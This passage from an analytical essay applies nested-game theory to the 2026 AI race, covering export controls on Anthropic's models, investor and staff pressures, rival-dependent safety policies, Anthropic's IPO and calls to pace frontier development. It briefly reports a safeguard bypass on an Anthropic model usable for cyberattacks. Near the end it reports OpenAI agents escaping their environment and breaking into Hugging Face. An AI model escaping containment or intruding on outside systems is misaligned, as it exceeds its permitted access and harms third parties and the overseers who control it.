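Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department did something that looked much like compulsory licensing. It ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the company's two most powerful models. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The government had never before enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

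The move looked bad for America's position in the race. It took a leading American company's newest models off the market, and Rozenshtein points out that it might have kept some of Anthropic's researchers from fixing the problems that worried the government. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) adds that the move was a warning to other countries not to build their future on American AI. Just Security contrasts the order with the administration's earlier hands-off approach to export restrictions.

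The government said it acted for security reasons. Sacks said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could help someone operate a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and exposed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other companies' models could also find.

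If Sacks's account is right, the race alone can explain the government's action, without domestic politics. A government that is ahead in a race has good reason to keep a dangerous tool away from its rivals, even if this does some harm to one of its own companies. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* strongly criticizes the administration but accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

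The second proposed arena is the administration's feud with Anthropic. In February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's models. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* explains that Anthropic had refused to loosen contract terms that barred using the models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic challenged this in court. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. An official who wants to punish a company, or to warn others not to defy the government, may accept some damage to the country's lead in AI.

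Later evidence for these readings is mixed. Rozenshtein noted on 15 June that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable abilities, which supports the feud as the explanation. But on 26 June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI did not have Anthropic's history of conflict with the administration, so this supports a general concern about security. It could also mean that OpenAI had learned from Anthropic's experience, as the Center for American Progress believes.

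Also on 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed selected partners to use Mythos 5. His letter said that "appropriate safeguards are in place", according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos*. The department lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, less than three weeks after imposing them, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. The quick reversal fits less well with the feud reading, because an administration that mainly wanted to hurt Anthropic could have kept the controls for longer. It is consistent with either a security problem that the company had fixed or an overreaction that officials came to regret.

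### One leader or many officials

The reversals of May and June look less puzzling if different people made the decisions. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* describes a three-way fight over AI policy between the Commerce Department, the intelligence agencies and officials friendly to industry. A White House official told TechCentral.ie that Sacks wanted a more hands-off approach, that Hegseth thought this didn't go far enough, and that the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, was stuck between them. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that by mid-June, Sacks had stepped back from day-to-day work and Lutnick was near the centre of AI policy.

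Putnam recommends treating "the state" as a plural noun, because senior officials disagree about the national interest on nearly every important issue. Disagreement among officials is a different explanation from Tsebelis's, which requires a single actor who trades a loss in one arena for a gain in another. If Sacks's side won in May and Lutnick's in June, each man may have done what he thought best for the country, and perhaps nobody traded anything. The combined policy would then be inconsistent even though no individual made a bad choice by his own standards. Lagerspetz gave a similar account of the Finnish Socialists.

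The factions don't explain everything. Sacks had wanted fewer rules, but he publicly defended the June order. He may have found the evidence of danger convincing, or he may have acted out of loyalty to the administration. Only loyalty would involve another arena.

### China's limits on American chips

China's government also had to decide whether to allow imports of the H200. Its strategy of becoming self-sufficient in semiconductors gives it a reason to keep foreign chips out, but companies trying to build competitive AI have a reason to want them now. In August 2026, Beijing let ByteDance and Tencent import some under case-by-case licences (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). US licences are thought to have allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of these had to stay outside mainland China.

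On the domestic reading, two powerful companies resisted the national strategy and won a partial exemption. Chinese chipmakers kept most of the protected market, while the AI developers got some of the hardware they wanted. This resembles one of Putnam's package deals, in which a government gives each group enough to secure its consent. To confirm this reading, we would need to know who in Beijing asked for the licences and what officials expected to happen if they refused.

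A planner who cared only about competition with the United States could have chosen the same policy. A limited supply of imported chips helps Chinese laboratories keep up today, while a protected home market helps build an industry that the United States cannot cut off. Chips kept in data centres abroad add computing power without taking many customers from Chinese manufacturers. When Nvidia stopped its shipments three months later, the worry about relying on American supplies looked well founded.

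Beijing also may not have been playing the game that American observers had in mind. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If that is right, turning away powerful chips may look suboptimal only to those who assume China is in that race.

The choice of companies doesn't show whether political influence or national competition drove the decision. If it was influence, the licences should have gone to the most influential firms, and if it was competition, to those that could make the best use of the chips. ByteDance and Tencent are huge companies and major AI developers, so they would have been among the likeliest recipients in either case.

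## The view that investors, staff and customers explain what AI companies do

An AI company that slows down may lose investors, researchers and customers as well as its place in the race, and its board may dismiss the chief executive. If these losses are large enough, the company may make a race move it would otherwise have avoided, like the developer in the earlier funding example. But the same people can also punish carelessness, so their pressure doesn't always push a company to go faster.

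### Four arenas beside the race

| Arena | Other players | What the company can gain or lose | Figures to watch | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | Investors, lenders, suppliers of computing power | Money for chips and data centres | Share price, funds raised, spending commitments | Mostly speed |
| Staff | Researchers and engineers | Skilled people and what they know | Resignations, hires, signatures on open letters | Either |
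| Customers | Businesses and individual users | Revenue | Sales growth, spending by existing customers | Speed, unless something goes wrong |
| Control | Founders, directors, trustees, voting shareholders | The power to decide, and executives' jobs | Votes and board seats | Whatever those in control want |

Capital matters so much because advanced AI needs enormous computing power. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had commitments of about $895.4 billion as it prepared to go public, nearly all of them for computing and infrastructure. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). At that rate, the commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue. Anthropic has around two decades to pay and is growing fast, but with commitments this large it can't easily go a year without a better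 model. In the notation used earlier, the commitments lower R and S, its payoffs for holding back. But Anthropic took them on itself, presumably in part to keep up with its rivals, so they are a better explanation of why it is hard for the company to stop racing than of why it started.

Companies across the industry face the same pressure. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Mills (2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years, and argues that they will have to outpace competitors to profit from this spending.

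Investors can lose from recklessness too. In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst lists ways a misbehaving AI agent could cost shareholders money, including lawsuits, tighter regulation and lost trust among business customers. But a company's promise to be careful may also put investors off. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose of developing AI responsibly. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this might lead some investors to value the shares less.

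Customers respond quickly to model quality. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 144% between the first and second quarters of 2026, but by only 47% between the second and third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes the slowdown partly to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with competitors', including OpenAI's Astra. Anthropic also reported net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year before. Customers who can increase their spending that quickly may also be able to move it to a competitor as quickly.

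Customers are hard to separate from the race because most of them reward a company for having a better model than its rivals. They form a distinct arena when they want something that doesn't help the company win, such as reliability or a contract without restrictions.

Staff can push a company to speed up or slow down. Many own shares, so they gain from a higher valuation, and ambitious researchers may want to work wherever the best models are. Others leave over the risks of AI. According to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026), Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic for this reason on 8 September 2026, and the company's head of alignment science publicly agreed with him the next day. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety, told Mills that employees at the AI companies keep asking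 themselves whether they should stop. A company's choice depends on the difference between how many staff would leave if it sped up and how many would leave if it slowed down, and one prominent resignation doesn't show either number.

Whether any of these groups can overrule the leadership depends on who controls the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, can elect a majority of the directors, and the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. The public shareholders can't dismiss the leadership for slowing down, so fear of being voted out by investors is a poor explanation for Anthropic's race moves. Investors can still influence the company through the price they will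 pay for new shares and the value of the shares its employees already own.

### Safety policies that depend on what rivals do

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what safeguards it requires. In April 2025 OpenAI added that if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". The company promised to do this only after confirming that the risks had changed. It also promised to announce the adjustment, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

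OpenAI's stated reason concerns the race, because a rival's behaviour may change how much good OpenAI's own restraint does. The payoffs in the funding example help show whether such a clause makes sense. If the rivals are in an assurance game with T = 3, R = 4, P = 1 and S = 0, a company could promise to hold back whatever happens. A rival that believed the promise would also hold back, since that would earn it 4, while racing would earn it 3. In the prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, R = 4, P = 3 and S = 0, the rival would respond to the same promise by racing, which would earn it 5 and leave the company with 0, its worst payoff.

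A promise to hold back only if the rival does is better than an unconditional promise in the prisoner's dilemma and just as good in the assurance game. If the rival believes the promise and knows that the company will see what it does, the rival has to choose between R, the payoff when both hold back, and P, the payoff when neither does. R is higher in both games. A company that thinks only about the race therefore has good reason to make its safeguards conditional, which explains the clause without a second arena.

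Any one careless developer can release a dangerous system. If five rivals each have a 10% chance of releasing one without proper safeguards in a given year, the chance that at least one will is 41%. Conditional promises that could hold between two companies are much more likely to fail among six.

OpenAI also had a visible incentive outside the race, having announced a $40 billion funding round led by the Japanese company SoftBank two weeks before it published the new framework. But the publicly known condition on part of that money concerned OpenAI's legal structure, not safeguards. Investors may still have preferred a company that could respond to competitors, but nobody has shown that they asked for the clause.

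Anthropic had bound itself more tightly than OpenAI. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for preventing catastrophes, set out the safeguards the company would need at each level of AI capability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In February 2026 Anthropic adopted a new version of the policy that replaced this pledge with what Semafor calls more flexible responses.

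Anthropic argued in the new policy that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It added that the more careful companies would then be unable to keep up their work on safety. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". PC Gamer quotes both statements. Anthropic (2026) added in its announcement that it had learned from more than two years of using the policy, and that the new version would make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

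This is the argument from the single-arena models, including Tan's "saviour premium". It also shows what Anthropic thought about its rivals. In an assurance game, a credible promise to pause would have encouraged those rivals to hold back too. Dropping the promise makes sense if Anthropic thought its rivals would race regardless, or had never believed the promise.

The timing only weakly supports an explanation based on money. Anthropic announced a $30 billion funding round twelve days before it changed the policy, so those investors had committed their money while the pause pledge was still in force. It didn't file to go public until June, when, according to Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*, it edged ahead of OpenAI. One of the main designers of the new policy had been pushing for the change for about a year, and earlier versions already included a warning that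 Anthropic might drop key commitments if competitors didn't make similar ones. But investors could have expected the change, and few would want to put billions into a company that might have to stop training its product. Their letters or the minutes of their meetings with the company could show whether this mattered.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over contract terms, which peaked in the same month, is evidence against the money explanation. A company that would give up any safeguard to keep a customer would have accepted the Pentagon's terms. The two decisions carried different risks, though, because losing one customer, even a very large one, threatens an AI company less than having to stop training models while its competitors continue.

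Rivalry alone would probably have produced both companies' policies, and it continues. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July, still has an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors".

### Anthropic's flotation and its safety threshold

On 19 November 2026 Anthropic went public in the largest initial public offering on record. The Associated Press put the base offering at 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion. The offering is an unusually clear test of this view because the size and date of the outside payoff are known.

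A company that sells shares to the American public has to file an S-1, which describes its business and the risks to investors. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz still thinks the filing played down both the danger and how much the company would sacrifice for safety. By his reading, Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did. Its business plan depended on using AI to build better AI, and it told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed at this.

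A company that wants a high price for its shares has a reason to sound normal. But investors can sue if its filing leaves out a serious risk, so going public also gave Anthropic a reason to be frank.

The company's statements about one safety threshold became steadily more alarming as the sale approached. The threshold, set out in its Responsible Scaling Policy, is for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that one way to meet it is for the company to "observe or expect" two years' worth of normal progress in one year. Automation must also be a plausible cause of much of the speed-up, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

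| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic disclosed |
|---|---|
| August | AI had sped up its research considerably, though the pace had not yet doubled |
| 26 October | It might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| 2 November | It had been late to identify an acceleration before, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | Its newest model, Mythos 5.2, didn't seem to have met the threshold, though this was uncertain |
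| 10 November | It had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

Zinner points out that the last two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. Anthropic said it relied on expectations because much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators". By the time a benchmark shows that progress has sped up, the research behind the speedup is already finished. The new statement appeared in an amendment to the S-1, and Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom.

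The outside evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR spent about eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the estimate had a wide range, from about 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR thought AI's own contribution probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

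METR doesn't accept payment from the companies it evaluates, although they give it access to their models. But Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the information "could accelerate other AI developers".

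METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. That is only 1.5% below 2, a trivial gap compared with the uncertainty in any such estimate, so telling the public that the figure was below 2 was accurate but not very informative.

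METR's evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). They thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, though most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they hadn't. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project, read the later assessment as showing that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by the autumn (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

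Pressure from investors is unlikely to explain why Anthropic understated its progress in August. Anthropic told investors that it needed AI to speed up its research, so if it were trying to impress them, it would have been tempted to exaggerate. Worried employees, customers and politicians are a more plausible audience. But rivalry within the AI race itself explains the wording equally well. If competitors learned how much automation had sped up Anthropic's work, they might invest more in automation themselves. Anthropic gave much the same reason for its redactions in November.

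The more important decision was to continue at full speed after meeting the threshold. According to Zinner, the policy's plans at this point include recording critical AI development work, using AI to look for security threats, and testing alignment and safeguards more rigorously. None of this requires the company to slow down. Anthropic had separate, tougher recommendations for the whole industry, but said it could not commit to following them alone.

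If Anthropic had announced a slowdown in early November and this had lowered the offer price by 1%, the sellers of the shares would have received about $813 million less. Anthropic and OpenAI were also, in effect, racing each other to the stock market. Being overtaken could have cost Anthropic even more, since analysts cited by the Washington Examiner doubted that investors had the appetite for two giant AI flotations at once.

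Other facts make the capital explanation less convincing. Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, according to Mowshowitz, so it wasn't short of money. Its founders had arranged to keep control after the sale. It had also accepted worse results shortly before asking the public to invest, going from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. Rijo reports that the main causes were $5.0 billion of computing power rented at short notice, at much higher prices than under its long-term contracts, and a $2.0 billion charge for a programme that matches donations.

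Anthropic could have made a profit by renting less computing power, but it would then have had less to offer customers and researchers. Growth investors may have approved of the spending, so this doesn't rule out a capital motive, but it suggests that Anthropic cared about more than looking profitable. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also publicly asked the industry to slow down two months before the flotation. AI stocks fell after the weekend of his request, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. A company concerned mainly with its share price would be unlikely to have chosen that moment to ask.

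The timing of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 release is weak evidence that it was meant to impress investors. Anthropic published the model's safety documentation ten days before the company went public, but it had released several other models that year. A company that releases a model every six weeks has about a one-in-four chance of releasing one in any given ten-day period.

Rivalry would probably have kept Anthropic moving at full speed even without a flotation. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks Anthropic and OpenAI see their situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither wants to slow down without some assurance about the other. The flotation pushed Anthropic in the direction it was already going, so its behaviour before the sale isn't enough to show how much the money mattered. Its behaviour now may be more informative. If it becomes more cautious after raising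 the money, and neither its rivals nor the evidence about risk has changed, the sale probably affected its decisions. If it doesn't, its enormous computing commitments could still be putting pressure on it.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The Associated Press reported that the three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety.

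Korbak says OpenAI objected to the manner of communicating with METR, and that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

If OpenAI's account is right, rivalry alone can explain the dismissals. Any company in a close race has reason to protect its secrets, and a rule that employees can break without consequences won't keep those secrets safe for long. METR isn't a competitor, but information given to an outside body can spread further. The dismissals would still have harmed safety, because the company lost three people who worked on it and others may have become more cautious about raising concerns.

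The researchers' account suggests a different motive. A company may want to control what outsiders learn about its models because bad news could frighten investors, customers or regulators. OpenAI had been preparing to go public, so the capital payoff was foreseeable. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in September that safety concerns would delay the listing, which made that payoff less immediate. Firing safety researchers was also bound to anger some of their colleagues, an obvious loss in the staff arena.

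How OpenAI treats other employees would be better evidence than either side's statement. If it has fired people in product or engineering teams for similar breaches, that supports its account, but if people who committed such breaches kept their jobs, the researchers' suspicions look more reasonable. The public record doesn't settle which is true, and this case shouldn't count as evidence for the theory of nested games until it does.

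### What OpenAI's founders wrote in private

Companies choose their public explanations carefully, so private documents written before a decision are often better evidence of motive. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI put some emails and diary entries into the public record, along with sworn testimony. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and later started a competitor, xAI, sued in 2024, alleging that OpenAI had abandoned its non-profit mission. OpenAI denies this.

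The earliest emails are about the race. In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. He therefore thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Altman made this familiar argument, that a rival will build AI anyway, when he had no AI investors to please.

OpenAI's founders wanted capital because they thought they couldn't compete without it. In December 2018, after leaving the board, Musk told his former colleagues that they needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". OpenAI created a for-profit arm a few months later. If the founders wanted capital mainly to catch up with Google, it was a means of winning the race rather than a separate reason for racing.

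At least one of them also had a private financial reason to think about a for-profit structure. Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, asked himself in a 2017 diary entry, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" OpenAI says that Musk's lawyers quoted the diary selectively. The entry shows that Brockman had noticed the payoff before the company changed its structure. But someone who wonders how to get rich can also believe in the mission, and we can't tell from the entry which motive decided anything.

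The best evidence of a nested game is a dispute over control. In 2017 the founders agreed they would need a for-profit company but couldn't agree on who should run it. That September, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, wrote to Musk and Altman. They told Musk that his proposed structure could give him absolute control over AGI. They asked Altman why the title of chief executive was so important to him, and whether AGI was truly his main motivation. The talks failed, and Musk left the board in February 2018.

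In the contest with Google alone, this was a bad result for everyone, because a small laboratory that badly needed money lost its most important backer. It makes more sense as part of a fight over control. Musk may have been willing to weaken OpenAI rather than support a company he didn't run, while his colleagues gave up his money to stop him from dominating it. The emails show that all of them were aware of this second arena at the time, which is the separate evidence that Tsebelis's theory requires. Sutskever and Brockman may still have been thinking more about safety than about their own power, since they said they wanted to avoid a dictatorship based on AGI.

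The litigation record is selective because lawyers on each side chose documents that helped their case. What the founders of a small laboratory wanted in 2017 may also be a poor guide to the motives of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

The testimony also covers a later fight over control. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The board had the legal power to dismiss him but couldn't stop employees from leaving. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, offered jobs to Altman and any employees who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. A planned sale of employees' shares, which valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, was also at risk. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

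The employees' threat to leave served both their loyalty and their financial interests, so the number of signatures doesn't show which mattered more. The directors' expectations are easier to judge, because Sutskever, who was one of them, testified in 2025 that he had not expected the employees to feel strongly either way. If the other directors expected the same, they failed to foresee how the staff would respond, rather than knowingly risking the company to gain something in another arena. Sutskever himself signed the letter demanding Altman's return.

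## Why companies that race also ask for limits

In 2026 the leading AI companies asked for limits on their race while continuing to race. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI could soon automate AI research, and that progress might then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace this work. Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

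On 6 September, three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*). On 12 September Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. Within twenty-four hours, leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed with him, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. On 4 December, after Anthropic had released more powerful models and gone public, Kaplan (2026) published data on its models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* to help the companies agree on limits.

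### Contests over the rules

Racing while asking for limits fits Tsebelis's second kind of nested game, institutional design, in which an actor plays by the existing rules while trying to replace them. The companies' behaviour looks inconsistent to someone who assumes the rules of the race are fixed.

Tsebelis calls an institution efficient if it serves the interests of all or almost all the actors, and redistributive if it serves one coalition at another's expense. Redistributive institutions are either "consolidating", if they protect the current winners, or "new deal", if they split the winning coalition and turn losers into winners. He finds efficient institutions in Belgium, consolidating ones in the rules that successive winning coalitions adopted in France, and a new deal in the British Labour party's rule changes of 1979 to 1981. He complains that economists tend to treat all institutions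 as efficient, while Marxists treat them all as redistributive.

Tsebelis stops at classifying institutions because nobody yet knows the laws of political invention. The political scientist William Riker called such invention an art, "heresthetics", and thought its laws could not be known. Tsebelis's categories therefore can't predict which rule a company will propose. They are useful only once a proposal is detailed enough to show who would gain.

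Tsebelis also thinks the choice of institution depends heavily on what the actors know about the future. A company sure of staying ahead has reason to want a rule that protects its lead, while one that may be behind next year has more reason to want a rule it could accept whether it was ahead or behind.

### When a racing company gains from a limit

In the earlier example of two developers with a funding arena, each gets 1 + 2*w* if both race and 4 if both hold back, where *w* is the weight a developer gives to funding. A binding limit on both would therefore raise each developer's payoff by 3 − 2*w*.

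| *w* | Both race | Binding limit on both | Gain from the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 1.4 | 3.8 | 4 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | −1 |

When *w* is between 0.5 and 1.5, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each one races but would gain from a law that stopped them both. Racing is then consistent with asking for limits, so a company's failure to slow down doesn't prove it insincere. But the gain shrinks as *w* rises, so a company under heavy pressure from investors can be expected to lobby less hard for a limit, even if it sincerely wants one.

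Below 0.5, the developers would be in an assurance game, where trust would be enough and they wouldn't need a law. The heads of four rival companies agreed in public within a day, which is about as much reassurance as words can give. The race continued anyway, so either they didn't believe each other or they weren't in an assurance game.

Above 1.5, the developers are in a deadlock, and a binding limit would leave both worse off. A company in this position might still call for one to please its staff, its customers or worried politicians, but it would hope the call failed.

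This last result assumes that the funding disappears when both companies hold back. But if the law slows every company down, investors who want to own part of an AI company may have no faster company to invest in. If half the funding remains, a binding limit gives each company a payoff of 4 + *w*, which is better than what it gets when both race, as long as *w* is below 3. So even companies that care a lot about money could want a limit if it covers all their competitors.

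Amodei's plan has three steps, divided as one would expect from a company in a prisoner's dilemma. On its own, Anthropic committed only to the first, which gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access to its work. The limits on speed come in the second and third steps, which need coordination among companies in democracies and then among governments. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. The company adds that it would expect coordination on pacing to shift these numbers.

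Rivals will keep to a limit only if they can check on each other, but the evidence they need for this may also help them catch up. Anthropic gave that reason for redacting most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its assessment of the company. An evaluator who sees all the evidence and tells competitors only whether the company is complying could make a limit enforceable without revealing the company's methods.

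OpenAI is a partial exception to the pattern. After its AI agents escaped from their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, it paused parts of its frontier development without waiting for anyone else. A company can evidently stop some of its own work alone when the danger is immediate, but Astra still came out within days of the appeal.

### The case that almost everyone would gain

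The signatures on the July statement are the best evidence for the efficient reading. The signers came from companies in very different positions, including Meta and Thinking Machines, a much younger laboratory. If a limit would only protect the leaders, senior scientists at other companies would have had little reason to ask for one. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", which is the situation of players in a prisoner's dilemma.

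But signing the statement required little of the signatories. They requested tools for pacing, not a slower pace, and people who disagree about whether to slow down may agree that it would be good to have the option. The personal comments on the statement also don't necessarily represent the employers' views.

A limit that raises the companies' average payoff may still hurt the one behind. Suppose *w* = 1, so each gets 3 from racing, and a limit would preserve part of the leader's advantage. The leader gets 4 + *a* and the laggard 4 − *a*. If *a* is 0.5, both do better than by racing, and the limit is efficient. If *a* is 2, the leader gets 6 and the laggard only 2, so the limit is consolidating. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That makes a limit easier for leading companies to accept, but their competitors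 might object to it for the same reason.

### The case that the leaders would lock in their position

*How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (Global Times, 2026) argues at length that leading AI companies call for limits to consolidate their position. The newspaper, which belongs to China's Communist Party, quotes a Beijing analyst, Zhang Xiaorong, who thinks the front-runners are trying to turn a short-term lead into lasting barriers. It notes that Amodei's essay appeared a day after news of Anthropic's plans for a record share sale. Anthropic had also recently made deals for computing power, including one worth $35 billion with Lambda and one worth $45 billion with Nscale.

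Liu Dian of Fudan University explains that the barriers would come from the cost of audits and safety tests, which established companies can absorb but newcomers may not be able to. If compliance cost $50 million a year, for instance, Anthropic would pay less than 0.1% of its annualized third-quarter revenue, while a start-up with sales of $100 million would pay half of its revenue.

American critics make related arguments but draw different conclusions. David Sacks called the proposal "a regulatory capture" and would prefer fewer rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. Karpf agrees that commercial incentives are driving a race to the bottom, but he objects to letting the industry regulate itself.

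The computing deals are weaker evidence than they look, since a company in a prisoner's dilemma would keep buying chips until a limit took effect. They do suggest that Anthropic didn't expect a strict limit soon, or that it thought a slower industry would still need the capacity. The timing of the essay is also ambiguous. Zhang suggests that talk of a slowdown could make weaker revenue growth look like responsible leadership, but it could also have scared away investors who were paying for growth.

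Anthropic's lead may not be secure enough for a strategy of locking it in through regulation to work. The company's growth had slowed when its models compared poorly with its rivals', so it knew its position could change quickly. It could fall to second before Congress passed a rule, and the rule might then protect a rival's lead.

### Washington's objection about China

The Trump administration replied that a limit would leave out the most important competitor, China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September that the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't, as Curi and colleagues report. He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. In its strongest form, the argument is that a law could free American companies from their prisoner's dilemma with each other, but the United States would then be holding back alone in a second, more dangerous race.

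Simple arithmetic shows how strong the objection is. Suppose China is nine months behind and maintains the speed at which both countries have been moving. If the United States slows to two-thirds of that speed, its lead will last 27 months, and it will make 18 months' worth of progress in that time. If it slows to half speed, its lead will last 18 months, and it will make nine months' worth. Either way, it will have delayed its own progress by nine months when China catches up. A country that slows down alone can't delay its progress by more than the length of its lead without falling behind.

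Amodei hopes that a slowdown will provide "even an extra year or two", so he needs either a longer lead or a slower China. This is why his plan calls for both cooperation with China and tight controls on the chips it can buy. On these crude assumptions, if the controls slowed Chinese progress by a quarter, the United States could move at two-thirds speed and gain three years of delay before China caught up. Chinese developers may also slow down somewhat if they have fewer American advances to learn from.

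American companies might all gain from the plan, which would make it an efficient institution among them. But its export controls would help to keep China behind, so Chinese officials could reasonably see it as a consolidating institution. On 14 September, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied to Amodei's argument about China by criticising "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The plan's third step needs China's agreement, which is harder to get if China sees the earlier steps as an attack.

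The White House did reach a smaller agreement with China, establishing a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Both countries can gain from the hotline without slowing down, so it doesn't show whether China would accept a limit.

### Voluntary promises

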